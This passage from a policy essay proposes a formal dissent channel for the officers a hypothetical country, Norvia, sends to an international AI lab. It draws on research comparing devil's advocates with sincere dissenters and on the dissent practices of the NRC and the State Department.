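If few people dare to dissent, a government could order someone to. Groups have long used devil's advocates, members assigned to argue against whatever the rest prefer. In two studies published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed.

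In one study, small groups that discussed a problem with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with an assigned devil's advocate. This held even when the others knew that the devil's advocate believed the position he had been assigned to argue. In the other study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held, while a sincere dissenter led them to consider the question from more sides. Nemeth suspects that people respond to the courage of someone who accepts unpopularity for a belief, and that someone playing a part can't show that courage.

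The studies used short discussions among people with little at stake, and they counted thoughts and solutions rather than correct decisions. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that decision-makers generally did better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice alone. So an assigned objector is probably better than no objector but worse than a sincere one.

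The more worrying result for a lab is that people became surer of themselves. If the council required one delegation to object to every training run, the other delegations might approve the runs with more confidence, because they had heard the objections and seen that nobody believed them. Norvia shouldn't require its officers to object. Asking an officer to write the best case against a proposal is still a good test of whether she knows that case, but it doesn't replace having someone who believes it.

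Governments may find it easier to identify an officer who sincerely opposes a proposal than to appoint one to argue against it. Suppose each resident officer has a 10 per cent chance of sincerely opposing a given proposal, and that officers form their views separately. The chance that at least one opposes it is then 34 per cent among Norvia's four officers and over 99 per cent among all 48 at the lab. In practice officers don't form their views separately, so the true chances are lower, but the twelve governments would often find a sincere opponent if they asked every officer.

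### A channel for Norvia

A delegation of five would rarely use a channel that depends on brave people choosing to use it. The NRC had roughly 3,800 employees in 2014 and received two or three opinions a year. At that rate, Norvia's five delegates would file one about every 300 years. Delegates vote on disputed questions far more often than a typical NRC employee does, but even if they were fifty times as likely to file, they would file only one opinion every six years, or one every two tours.

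Norvia should therefore make the statement of disagreement a routine part of every major vote, such as a vote to start a large training run, change the safety tests or release a model. The officer who follows the subject writes one page giving the staff's main claim, her own view, the evidence that explains the difference, and what she would do. The staff may correct her account of their claim, as they would at NASA, but don't see the rest. If she agrees with them, she says so and lists which of their claims she checked herself. Agreeing then takes about as much work as objecting, so saving effort is no longer a reason to agree.

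Suppose the evaluations officer had not lost her doubts about the shorter tests. On her page, she would report the staff's claim that the last four weeks of testing had found nothing in five models. She would add that five models are too few to tell whether those weeks are needed, and estimate a one-in-ten chance that they would catch something in the next model. She might propose starting the training run after two weeks and finishing the tests while it runs, with an agreement to stop if they find anything. The council delegate could then see that the dispute is over four weeks of risk, and that there is an easy way to reduce it.

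The council delegate also heads Norvia's delegation, and he may prefer a quiet meeting. So the page goes to him and to the three officials at the same moment, and he can add a comment but can't change it or hold it back. If they decide against her, she can send it on to a deputy minister who has no responsibility for the lab. The national audit office, which already holds her sealed estimates, gets a copy and watches the deadline. Because council papers arrive two weeks before a vote, the whole procedure has to fit into ten working days:

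| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The papers arrive, and the officer sends them to the engineers at home |
| 5 | She sends her page to the council delegate and the three officials |
| 6 | They tell her how they intend to vote, and why |
| 7 | If she still disagrees, she writes to the deputy minister |
| 9 | The deputy minister answers in writing |
| 10 | The council votes |

The answer must address each of the officer's points and say which ones the government accepts. If no answer arrives by the ninth day, the council delegate must ask the council to postpone the vote, and abstain if it refuses. One abstention among twelve rarely changes a result, so an officer couldn't use the rule to paralyse the lab, but a deputy minister would have to explain why Norvia had no position. Once the officer has her answer, she carries out her instructions, as a dissenter at the NRC must. Answers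 to disagreements that aren't tied to a vote can take up to 30 working days.

With six council meetings a year and two major votes at each, the delegation would write 12 pages a year. If each page takes half a day, that is six days of work. The deputy minister would probably see two or three of the pages.

Lab staff also need a way to reach delegates, because an engineer who thinks a test was badly run knows more about it than any officer. The right to talk to delegates without permission isn't enough if everyone can see who is talking to whom. An engineer should be able to write to any officer, or ask a colleague or the lab's ombudsman to pass on a message without naming the engineer, as a surrogate does at the NRC. The officer should acknowledge the message within two working days, check what she can without identifying the source, and tell the source the result.

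Managers could fairly object that staff might use delegates to refight arguments about budgets or promotions, and that a message to one officer could give one government technical secrets that the others lack. The officers should turn away personnel complaints and pass any message about safety to all twelve delegations within a few days. If the message contains a dangerous technical detail, they can share the concern and keep the detail at the lab.

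### How the channel could fail

A captured delegate has no disagreement to report, but the channel can help the audit office distinguish her from one who is afraid to report hers. If a delegate's sealed estimate of the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, the staff's is 2 per cent, and her pages keep reporting no disagreement, she is holding something back. The audit office could ask her about it in private.

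Delegates would stop using the channel faster if their dissents got no real answer. An officer who receives three polite replies that ignore her evidence won't write a fourth dissent. Norvia can publish each year how many dissents it received, how many it answered in time and how many changed its vote. A year with no dissents isn't necessarily bad, as Harrison argued, but five in a row should be a cause for concern.

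Retaliation would more often be petty than dramatic. The staff might stop inviting the officer to meetings where they discuss early results, and her ministry might pass her over for its next good post because it remembers her as difficult. Neither leaves much evidence, and the NRC's inspector general couldn't prove a link even with access to the ratings. Norvia can at least record which meetings the officer attends and compare her attendance in the months before and after a dissent. The job it promised her at home will also help. Norvia should refuse any request from the lab to recall her unless the lab gives its reasons in writing to the audit office.

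The more people sign a dissent, the harder it is to keep private. In January 2017 about a thousand American officials signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. It reached the press before the department had formally received it, and the president's spokesman said they should "either get with the program or they can go". Berndt and Holzer argue that leaks turn the channel into a weapon against the dissenters or against senior officials. A leak can also be the only way the public learns that experts objected. At a lab that handles dangerous abilities, though, a leaked page could help an attacker find weak tests. Norvia should ask each officer to write alone, keep technical details in a separate annex, and share the page only with the few people who need it. It could publish dissents after a fixed number of years, once the details are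 no longer dangerous.

Politicians can use a private dissent against their opponents even if nobody leaks it. After Kabul fell, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee demanded the embassy's dissent message. The State Department resisted for months, arguing that diplomats wouldn't write frankly if Congress could read what they wrote, but eventually let committee members see a version without the signatures. The department's concern was reasonable, but legislators also can't judge a government's decision without knowing what it had been told. Norvia could agree in advance to let a small parliamentary committee with security clearance read dissents with the writers' names removed. Governments might also use dissents against one another, by citing an officer's doubts about safety to win a larger share of the lab's computing power. Letting the other delegations see the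 evidence behind such doubts would make that harder.

The channel also depends on the capital wanting good advice. Suppose Norvia's economy ministry is close to a domestic AI company that hopes to use the lab's models. The ministry might press for early release, and an officer's warning would go to the people who least want it. If the company competes with the lab, the ministry might instead reward officers for finding dangers. An honest officer who thinks the lab's staff are right would then be the dissenter, and her own government would call her captured. Kwak's officials absorbed the outlook of the industry they met most often, which for the three officials in the capital could easily be the domestic one.

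A deputy minister from the same government can't fully solve this, though one from a ministry without industrial clients would help. The audit office and the parliamentary committee don't answer to the economy ministry, so they should receive the officer's pages whatever the ministry decides. The twelve governments could go further and let any officer send a safety concern to a joint ombudsman whom no single government can dismiss. Some governments would think this encourages disloyalty, and an officer would find it awkward to use the ombudsman against her own employer. A government could limit this option to cases where the officer believes people may be seriously harmed, and where her government has ignored her or told her to change her findings.
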